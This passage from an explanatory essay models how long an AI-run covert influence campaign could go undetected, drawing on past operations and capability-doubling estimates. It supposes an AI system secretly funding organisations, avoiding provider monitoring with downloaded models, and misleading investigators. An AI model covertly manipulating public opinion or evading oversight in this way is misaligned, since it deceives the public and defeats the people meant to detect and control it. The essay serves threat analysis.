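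The range for careful posting is wider partly because the Iranian broadcaster's network began long before Facebook was looking for such activity, although the pro-American accounts lasted almost five years while it was looking. LKM Company's sites came to light sooner, partly because Anthropic could read the operators' prompts. A system using only a downloaded model might last longer. The Zurich experiment's posts are the closest to what a careful system might write, but the experiment's four months or so of posting are only a minimum for how long such a system could go unnoticed, because the researchers ended it themselves.

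The cases involving real people and institutions vary even more in how long they lasted, perhaps because Peace Data and the Burke Institute had little history, while the two longest operations relied on the reputations of accredited organisations and famous writers. An AI system that set up a fake think tank might be caught within a year or two, but one that secretly funded a respected organisation might go unnoticed for much longer, since the organisation's spokespeople would be real and sincere.

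Such a system would still need money and at least a few people to sign documents, and it could not attend meetings in person. Investigators are also looking at this kind of work more closely. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation that hid behind fake journalists and a think tank. OpenAI had records of both because the operators used its models.

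An operation could run longer than the upper ends of these ranges, because the table leaves out operations that nobody has found. The ranges also end at exposure, and no past case shows how much longer it would take to establish that an AI system had started the campaign. Investigators might stop at a plausible wrong answer. If they traced the accounts to a company that paid for the servers, they would have little reason to ask whether anyone there knew about the campaign.

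### Seven doublings

A delay would matter more if AI systems improved quickly in the meantime. Researchers measure this partly by task length, the time a skilled person would need for a task that an AI system can complete. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If the trend holds, a delay of 28 months, the same as Spamouflage's, would span seven doublings:

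2⁷ = 128

When such a campaign began, the best systems might be able to complete tasks that take a person one hour. By the time anyone exposed it, newer systems could complete tasks that take 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. The system behind the campaign would benefit only if it could switch to the newer models, and completing longer tasks doesn't necessarily make a system more persuasive. Investigators could use the newer models too, but they would have no particular reason to use them on a campaign they hadn't noticed.
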